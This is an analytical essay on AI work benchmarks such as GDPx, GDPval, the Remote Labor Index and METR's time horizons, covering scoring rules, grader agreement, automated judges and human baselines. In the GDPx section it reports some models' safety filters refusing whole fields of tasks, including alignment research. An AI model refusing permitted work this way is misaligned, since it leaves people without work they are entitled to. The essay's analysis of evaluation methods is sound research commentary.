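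The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on another set of 91 tasks. At least one model scored 50% or more on 60 of them, but Claude Fable 5, the leading model, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or returned unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources, and these are the mistakes a busy reviewer is most likely to miss.

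All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for work that nobody would accept, but it doesn't show how close an AI came. A model that meets 19 of 20 criteria gets the same zero as one that returns an empty file.

#### GDPx

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. It made the tasks with 14 specialist companies. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% at launch, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Tasks in those two fields are graded pass or fail by default. When models all score zero, a law firm can't use the results to decide which of them to try first.

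Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% by November 26. They also published a second ranking that gives partial credit in finance and law, to learn more from those tasks.

That ranking leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, the three fields in which some models' safety filters block requests. A blocked task lowers a model's score on the main ranking. Suppose a model could do 20% of the tasks in every field but refuses everything in these three. If all 11 fields count equally, it scores 14.5%. Kan and colleagues think either ranking is defensible, and the better choice depends on the purpose. A customer gets no work from a model that refuses, but a refusal isn't evidence that the model would have failed.

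None of these scores estimates a share of all work. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the strongest models to matter most, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. It also wanted tasks that current models rarely solve, to leave room for future models to improve.

#### Essential and minor points

Testers can publish both the average share of criteria met and the share of tasks that pass, but they still have to decide which omissions are serious enough to fail a piece of work. Suppose tax advice passes if it meets 95% of a rubric with 40 equally weighted criteria. In Surge AI's example, the client, Anna, is selling her condo. An answer that omitted the deadline that might cost her the tax break but met the other 39 criteria would score 97.5% and pass, while an answer with three small formatting faults would score 92.5% and fail. Giving the deadline more weight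 helps, and making it a condition of passing solves the problem, provided that whoever writes the rubric knows which criteria are essential.

### How reliable the AI has to be

The required success rate also depends on the task. Suppose nobody checks the AI's work, using it saves an amount $C$ per task compared with paying a person, and a bad result costs $L$. If the person gets the task right a fraction $h$ of the time, the AI is the cheaper choice when its success rate $p$ satisfies

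$$p \ge h - \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose using an AI saves $100 per task, and the person it replaces is right 98% of the time. If a mistake costs $1,000, as it might in a product catalogue, an AI that is right 88% of the time is good enough. If a mistake costs $100,000, the AI has to be right 97.9% of the time. An estimate that requires 95% accuracy on every task is too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second.

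Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, included accuracy requirements for each task in their estimate of how much work is worth automating. They studied 420 O\*NET tasks in which a computer could do some of the visual work, and used a survey of 3,778 domain experts to determine how accurate the result of each task must be. They then estimated the cost of training a vision model to different levels of accuracy. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy.

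A firm will therefore often buy a moderately accurate system and keep people for the remaining cases, even when full automation is technically possible. Li and colleagues estimate that when each firm develops its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of that share comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply if all firms can share one system, because the cost of the last few points of accuracy is then spread over far more work.

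Their model measures the work left for people by how much uncertainty the AI leaves. An inspector who has to sort a fault into one of 16 equally likely types needs four yes-or-no questions to identify it. If an AI narrows the choice to two types, the inspector needs only one. If the inspector's time is proportional to the number of questions, the AI saves three quarters of it. But it saves no time if the inspector can't trust the shortlist and has to consider all 16 types anyway.

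Li and colleagues treat each task as a set of classification decisions, which suits looking for defects much better than drafting a will. But their general point should also apply to written work, because the harm from a mistake varies just as much there.

Each evaluator in the MIT survey applies the standards of their own job, which is another way to allow for differences between occupations. This makes the scores more meaningful within an occupation but harder to compare across occupations. The share of answers usable without edits was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0% (for the written parts of those jobs only). The models may be worse at law, or people who do legal work may have stricter managers in mind.

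### How far human graders agree

GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they had only two options and chose each equally often, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. If one of the two pieces of work really is better and graders make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time, since both are right in 68% of cases and both are wrong in 3%.

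Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If graders are wrong 18% of the time, an AI whose work is truly better in 10% of cases would appear to win 24%, while an AI at 48% would appear to win 49%. The graders can't have been wrong that often on every comparison, because then even a model whose work was never better would have won about 18%, and GPT-4o won only 12.5%. They probably disagreed mostly about close cases. Some of these may have no right answer, as when one client would prefer a short report and another a thorough one.

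Using more graders evens out individual mistakes but takes more expert time. For the published results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for every model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about a full working year of expert time. In the MIT survey, the number of ratings works out to about one per answer. This made it possible to cover thousands of tasks, but it doesn't show how often two evaluators would have agreed.

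Adding graders doesn't correct for a preference that most of them share. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval's slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 led on plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that attractive layout won points even when the content was no better. That is plausible, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, and a well-designed slide is better than an ugly one. Graders could also sometimes guess which model they were reading, because Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

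### Why an automated judge inflated the scores

Expert grading is expensive, so testers would like to use an AI instead. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions as before, the grader would be right about 75% of the time. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes favour one side, which can matter more than the number of mistakes.

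The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an AI agent that opens and inspects the AI's deliverable and the professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as human graders had, then tried it on two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
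|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, people accepted 15 of the 240 projects and the judge accepted about 43. Even if those 43 included all 15, the judge wrongly accepted at least 28 of the 225 projects that people had rejected, or 12%. For the earlier models, this rate was at most about 3%, because the judge accepted so little of their work. The judge's standards hadn't changed, but the newer models' failures were harder to recognise.

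One commission asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. To notice the model's flaws, a grader has to open the file in the right program and look at the geometry. Current agents operate professional software badly, so an AI judge tends to miss faults for the same reason that the AI under test leaves them in. Setting the judge's strictness using older AI models couldn't prevent this if most of their failures were visible at a glance.

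The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Models whose failures look more convincing also tend to do more acceptable work, so a judge that responds partly to appearances can still tell which models are better. It is much less reliable at measuring the gaps between them. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, but the judge accepted only 5% more.

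An automated judge could still save human graders a lot of work. If it rarely rejects projects that people would accept, the graders need to grade only the 43 GPT-5.5 projects it accepted, plus a random sample of the other 197 to check that assumption. They would need a new sample for each new model, because the judge's error rate on one generation was a poor guide to its error rate on the next.

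## Measuring difficulty by how long people take

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures what an AI can do in human working time instead of as a percentage. An AI with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR avoids most of the problems with graders by choosing tasks that software can score, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

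### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR later expanded the set to 228. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that simulates trades takes eight hours.

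The calculation has four steps:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and two hours average out at one hour.
2. The AI gets the same instructions and tries each task six times without help. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
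3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

This measure of difficulty does not include how long the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

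The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the AI's success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$. METR estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI. Every time $t$ doubles, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by $\beta$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.69, which means that each doubling halves the odds, and that the AI has even odds on two-hour tasks.

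| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a steeper curve, the two horizons would be closer together.

### What a stricter success rate does to the horizon

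OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. These two points determine the curve, with $\beta$ at about 0.57, so anyone can use it to estimate horizons at higher success rates.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
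| 95% | About 4 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR has chosen not to publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The required success rate can change which AI ranks higher. At a 50% success rate, xAI's Grok 4 could do tasks that take people 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, but o3 was ahead at 80%.

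The 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon for GPT-5, but 14 times as long for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Quoting only the 50% figure makes Opus 4.6 look six times as capable as GPT-5, although its 80% horizon is only two and a half times as long.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes could still be highly reliable on many much longer tasks, though six attempts per task are too few to prove it.

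The same pattern appears throughout METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the fitted curves were right and attempts were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that horizon curves don't identify the risk of failure within a task, whereas repeated runs can. This matters when the AI can retry a task. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts and a reliable check would raise the success rate to 87.5%, but if the AI always completed half the tasks and never completed the rest, the rate would stay at 50%.

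### From 50 minutes to a working week

In early 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and projected that it would reach a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Growth has since been faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest measured horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, a figure that reflects a correction to METR's first estimate.

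That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the point where an AI fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the AI, and its suite was running out of them. METR (2026) noted in January that only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times; it relied on estimates for the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the 96 tasks of a minute or more whose lengths METR had measured, and long tasks are scarce there too. Three quarters of the tasks take less than 1.3 hours, and the longest takes 18.5. Yet tasks longer than four hours, for which there is the least evidence, account for 74% of the total human time in that set.

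Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis also affect the results more. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. From May, METR's public chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a harder task suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now do tasks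 that take a person about a working week. The doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they double every seven months. The new figures fit the older ones reasonably well. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about 15 months at 3.6 months each, and the update came 15 months after GPT-5. At the same rate, the horizon would reach a working month by mid-2027, well before the range that Kwa and colleagues projected.

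The 40 hours presumably refer to a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still between five and 14 times shorter, it is roughly three to eight hours.

METR estimated the new tasks' human times instead of measuring them, presumably because measuring them would take too much professional time. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Four attempts at a week-long task would take 160 hours, so 16 such tasks would take about as long as all the original attempts combined. METR also uses only the times of successful attempts, and only about half of the attempts at the longer original tasks succeeded.

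Errors in time estimates can distort the trend as well as the level. Suppose the estimates are right for short tasks but double the true times for long ones. If the AI frontier actually moved from five hours to 20 in 11 months, it would seem to have moved from five to 40. The doubling time would appear to be 3.7 months instead of 5.5.

Checks on the older data are somewhat reassuring. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves changed much more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a different benchmark and found a doubling time of about five months, but its human times came from a language model. Neither check covers the week-long tasks.

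### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

A time horizon is informative only if an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The rate falls steeply on METR's software tasks, but two large studies of other work found little or no decline.

| | METR, GPT-5 | MIT survey | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly software | Text-based tasks from O\*NET | Freelance projects |
| Source of human times | Mostly timed attempts | Evaluators' reports | Freelancers' reports |
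| Who decides on success | Software | Workers in the occupation | Human evaluators |
| Effect of a tenfold increase in length | From 60% to 19% | From 60% to 53% | Flat or slightly rising |

The first result follows from GPT-5's two horizons. The curve for Opus 4.6 is less steep, falling from 60% to 31%, but that drop of 29 percentage points is still more than four times the drop of about 6.6 points that Mertens and colleagues found at MIT.

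A horizon means very little when the curve is as flat as theirs. Their fitted curve for all 41 models crosses 50% success at about 100 hours of human time and 80% at less than three seconds. They also calculate that the length of task at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, a faster rate than METR's, but this is the same progress as the rise from 60% to 70% success on tasks of an hour and a half. When length hardly affects success, even a small improvement in success greatly increases the length of task AI can do at a given success rate.

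#### Mixed kinds of work

Combining different kinds of work can hide how AI's success rate changes with project length. Suppose the short projects in a test are mostly music transcription, which AI does badly, and the long ones are mostly digital art, which it does well. The success rate could fall with length within each kind of work and still rise with length overall. The Center for AI Safety gives transcription as an example of work that a professional can do quickly but AI can't do, and digital art as an example of work that takes a person hours and an AI minutes.

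This explanation fails in the MIT data, at least for broad groups of occupations. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each group. In about half of the groups, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 9.7 points, and in the others it had no clear effect. No group's slope was close to METR's. Mixing strong and weak AI models doesn't explain the result either, because the overall slope became slightly flatter after controlling for the model, the occupation and the evaluator's background.

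Agents completed too few projects in the Remote Labor Index for the same check. The best agent completed about 38, an average of fewer than two in each of the index's 23 categories.

However, small numbers do not explain why success does not fall with project length across the index as a whole. Given the spread of project lengths, a typical project in the longer half takes about nine times as long as one in the shorter half. If success fell with length as steeply as GPT-5's does on METR's tasks, about 31 of the best agent's 38 successes would be in the shorter half and seven in the longer half. An even split would then almost never occur by chance.

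#### Self-reported times

People misremember how long their work takes, and random errors in the times flatten the curve. In an ordinary regression, these errors multiply the slope by the share of the variation in recorded times that reflects real differences. The reports may be poor, but errors alone could explain the gap between GPT-5's slope and the MIT survey's only if that share were about 14%, which would make the reports nearly worthless.

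#### Human acceptance

Grading software fails a program for a single bug that a busy manager might overlook, and longer work has more chances for such a bug. If lenient judges explained the flat curve, a stricter pass mark should make it steeper. But in the MIT survey, the slope was slightly flatter for answers rated superior than for those rated sufficient. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators were also strict, rejecting 84% of the best agent's projects.

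Random mistakes by graders also flatten a curve. The agreement between GDPval's experts suggests an error rate of 18% on that benchmark. If MIT's evaluators were wrong as often, a true drop of 41 points would look like 26. Errors in the times and in the ratings compound. If 40% of the variation in times were real and evaluators were wrong 30% of the time, the 41 points would shrink to about 6.6. That is a lot of error, but the survey can't rule it out, because it has about one rating per answer and no independent timing.

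#### Selection of tasks

The researchers also chose their tasks very differently. METR wants tasks that people can't trivially split into smaller ones, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task in its suite involves debugging a system in which each fix reveals another problem. The length of METR's tasks therefore reflects steps that depend on one another, and a mistake by the AI at any step can spoil the result.

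Freelance projects may take a long time for other reasons. An illustrator spends hours drawing what an image generator produces at once, and those hours involve few decisions that could go wrong. In the MIT survey, requests and answers were short even for tasks that evaluators reported take days, so the AI did not have to complete days of dependent steps. If GPT-4's screening also removed many of the hardest long tasks, the curve would look flatter.

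Selection is the most plausible main explanation. The published results are evidence against explanations based on mixed occupations in the MIT survey, lenient pass marks, or small samples in the Remote Labor Index. But none of the three datasets can separate the effect of selection from errors in times and ratings, or from the difference between software and human scoring. A researcher could separate these effects by timing people on the same set of tasks, having both software and people judge the AI's results, and recording how many steps in each task depend on earlier ones.

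### A flat stretch in METR's own data

Even for METR's software tasks, the relation between length and difficulty is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve, a spline, that can only stay level or rise and has the same shape for all the AIs:

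$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The spline is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes them three. An AI whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases look the same size on METR's chart.

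Their second model also estimates a difficulty for each task from how all the AIs did on it. The time people take predicts this difficulty with some error, and tasks from the same family can share part of that error. Psychologists use the same techniques to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from one set of answers.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both new models did better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis changes the chart's earlier points more than its recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

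They also found that the ability scores from their second model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than that model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures the length of task an AI can do.

Nguyen and Fithian used data that stop at about 30 hours, short of the week-long tasks added in November, and they see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond that. If there is another flat stretch between 30 and 100 hours, AI could pass through it in a few months with little improvement. If the line gets steeper instead, steady progress will look like a slowdown.

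### Objections to the chart and METR's replies

Many objections are about how readers interpret the horizon, and METR agrees with several of them. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of a professional's work, because METR's tasks are well specified and need little background knowledge. It compares the AI with a new hire or outside contractor who has never seen the project.

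Critics also point out that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Among tasks of similar length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This supports their estimate of how fast AI is improving more than their estimate of how long a task it can do now. Even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the result provides little evidence about work that lacks both.

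METR answers the objection that the chart covers only software and related fields by saying that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. But this reply depends on each field having a meaningful horizon. The Center for AI Safety chose not to report one for the Remote Labor Index, and METR's own study found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them.

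Another dispute is about the shape of the trend. Moss, in a critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that METR's data can't distinguish between different growth paths and that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. When asked about the shape, METR answers that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That was a good argument at the time, but the doubling time has since roughly halved, so a single exponential from 2019 no longer describes the whole period.

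The broadest recent attack, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), targets forecasts built from the chart. It compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how well AI does the companies' own research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because benchmark makers need results they can check automatically.

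These comparisons are a serious problem for anyone who reads METR's horizons as forecasts of everyday work. They are less of a problem for METR's own measurements, because Naam's extrapolations convert scores on a broader index of AI capabilities into METR's units. The 80% mark also makes the comparison fragile. Real task lists include some requests that nobody could complete, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Adding such tasks to GPT-5's curve has very different effects on the two horizons:

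| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 15% | 1 hour 28 minutes | Under 5 minutes |
| 19% | 1 hour 16 minutes | About 40 seconds |
| 20% | 1 hour 13 minutes | None |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 39, more than the gap Naam found for OpenAI, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. It is unclear how many of the companies' tasks were impossible, so comparing 50% horizons would give better evidence of how far the benchmark overstates AI's performance on real research.

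## Choosing the people AI is compared with

The claim that an AI can do a five-hour task depends on who was timed. Studies compare AI with people in two ways. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a professional's work sets the quality that the AI has to match. In METR's tests, software checks the quality, and people's working times determine each task's length. Slow, meticulous people make an AI look worse on quality because their work is harder to match, but they raise its time horizon because the tasks it completes count as longer.

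### Whose work sets the standard

Suppose graders score wills out of 100. An AI's wills average 65, and everyone's scores, including the AI's, vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10. The share of wills on which the AI does better depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Question it answers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| An experienced expert (average 80) | Would a client who could have an expert do as well with AI? | 14% |
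| The freelancer who did the paid job (75) | Could AI have replaced the person this client hired? | 24% |
| An average worker (70) | Could AI replace a typical employee? | 36% |
| A manager's minimum (always 60) | Would an employer accept the work? | 69% |
| A novice (55) | Is an untrained person better off using AI's will than writing one? | 76% |

GDPval's experts belong in the top row. Many clients would never get such an expert, so the score understates how useful the AI is to them.

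The Remote Labor Index compares AI with freelancers whom clients had already paid for the work, so there is no need to guess who would have got the job. But the freelancers may have offered the researchers the projects they were proudest of, which would lower the measured share of work AI can do.

Evaluators in the MIT survey had to imagine both the average worker and the manager. If they imagined the average worker accurately, about half of real workers' answers would meet that standard, roughly the same as the 49.7% of AI answers that did. That would be a striking result, but nobody gave workers the same tasks, and the evaluators may have imagined better work than the average worker usually produces.

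Novices are the relevant comparison when no professional would have done the work, as when someone writes their own will to save money. Even then, a will written by AI can be better than an amateur's but still invalid.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR aims to time people who would plausibly do the task in real life. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, explained that timing random people would reveal little about real work. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that timing only capable people hides some of the difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein answered that METR leaves expertise out of the measure on purpose. AI can already answer questions that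 very few people can, yet it fails at longer, simpler jobs, and METR wants to measure that weakness.

People with the right skills still differ in how well they know a project. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's code repositories. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, giving 1 to code they could use unchanged.

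| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a script that stops with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

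The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs, knows where the relevant code is and can judge whether a quick patch will do. Contractors often had to look up the project's tools and techniques first. AI models didn't need to look up the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase.

The contractors' times predicted the AI's results better than the maintainers' did. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, so it should have succeeded more than half the time on the five issues that took maintainers 20 minutes or less, but its average score on them was about 0.35. All four contractor times in the table are well over 39 minutes, which would predict a success rate below half.

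When Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model, Cotra said it succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a human software engineer about five hours. If METR's contractors and maintainers differed as much on those tasks as on the four issues, a maintainer would need between 17 minutes and an hour for a five-hour task. Four issues are too few for a reliable conversion, and the real gap is probably smaller because METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge. But METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their day-to-day job.

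A more accurate description would be "five hours for a skilled outsider who has never seen the project." That figure is right for a firm that would otherwise hire a contractor, but a firm with its own maintainers needs to know how long they would take.

The difference also affects how much AI saves. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would cost at $143.61 an hour. A maintainer who earns the same but works ten times as fast also costs a tenth as much, so the most expensive of these runs would save almost no money. Someone also has to review the AI's code, which took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt. If the review takes that long on a five-minute issue, even an AI that is always right saves only a minute and a half.

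### The reanalysis of METR's human times

METR's method treats the human times as exact, although some are based on one or two attempts or on an estimate, and all of them exclude failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more.

| Change to the analysis | Effect | A five-hour horizon becomes |
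|---|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Five hours, less precisely |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer | 6.4 to 7.4 hours |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter | 11.5 or 2.2 hours |

Failed attempts contain information about how long a task takes. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and two others give up after four. METR's method would put the task's length at about 1 hour 25 minutes, the geometric mean of the two successful times. But two of the four people hadn't finished after four hours, so the median time for all four must be at least two hours.

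METR left failures out because its payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Someone who gives up after four hours, whatever the reason, has still shown that they need more than four, but a wrong guess after ten minutes shows much less about how long the person would need.

The factor of 2.3 comes from a sensitivity test of what would happen if METR had unknowingly hired unusually fast or unusually slow people for every task. It isn't evidence that METR did so. METR's own March 2026 analysis found a similar spread, with 80% of individual attempts within about three times the task's "true" length. Random differences between people partly cancel out over many tasks, but a systematic difference doesn't.

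Random errors in recorded task times still distort the results for the strongest models, because the longest recorded times are disproportionately likely to be too high. This makes an AI that completes those tasks look better than it is. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours by 25% to 40%. Counting failures would raise the figure again. Using an arithmetic mean would raise average task times by about 25%, according to a January note by METR (2026).

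#### Why the trend survives

Suppose typical professionals need $k$ times as long as METR's contractors on every task. An AI's horizon $h$ then becomes $kh$, and on METR's logarithmic chart

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h$$

Adding the same amount, $\log_2 k$, to every AI's value moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

For forecasts, the growth rate of AI's time horizon matters much more than its current length. In Kwa and colleagues' example, going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the pace they assumed. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would add about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the forecast would grow by another 4.8 years. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, misestimating the current horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts the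 forecast by only about four months.

The slope does change if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error. If they did, the recorded times for the hardest tasks would be too short for typical professionals, and AI's progress would look slower than it is.

METR argued in its January note that even errors related to task length have little effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. That is about 13 doublings, so an error that grows to twofold over that range changes the count by only one. The argument is weaker for recent progress, which spans only a few doublings, so a twofold error would distort it much more.

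A task can take much longer for someone who doesn't know the codebase. The people who labelled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, estimated how long each would take an engineer already somewhat familiar with the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors do four of the tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate. The labels therefore seem to underestimate outsiders' times mainly on the easy tasks, where learning the codebase takes up a larger share of the time.

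With those labels, the horizon grew 62-fold, from 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 51 minutes for o1. On METR's own tasks, it grew sixfold between the same models, from 6.4 minutes to 39. Kwa and colleagues think the labels shortened the doubling time. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets also contain different tasks.

### When people fail too

An AI that succeeds 70% of the time is nearly as reliable as qualified people if they succeed 75% of the time on the same tasks, even though it looks unreliable next to an imaginary worker who never fails. An employer would then care more about the price, how bad the failures are, and whether the AI and the people fail on the same tasks. If the AI succeeds only where people do, using both still gives a 75% success rate, but if their failures are independent, at least one of them succeeds 92.5% of the time.

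A small test can't reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from a 75% one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,250 attempts by the AI and another 1,250 by people.

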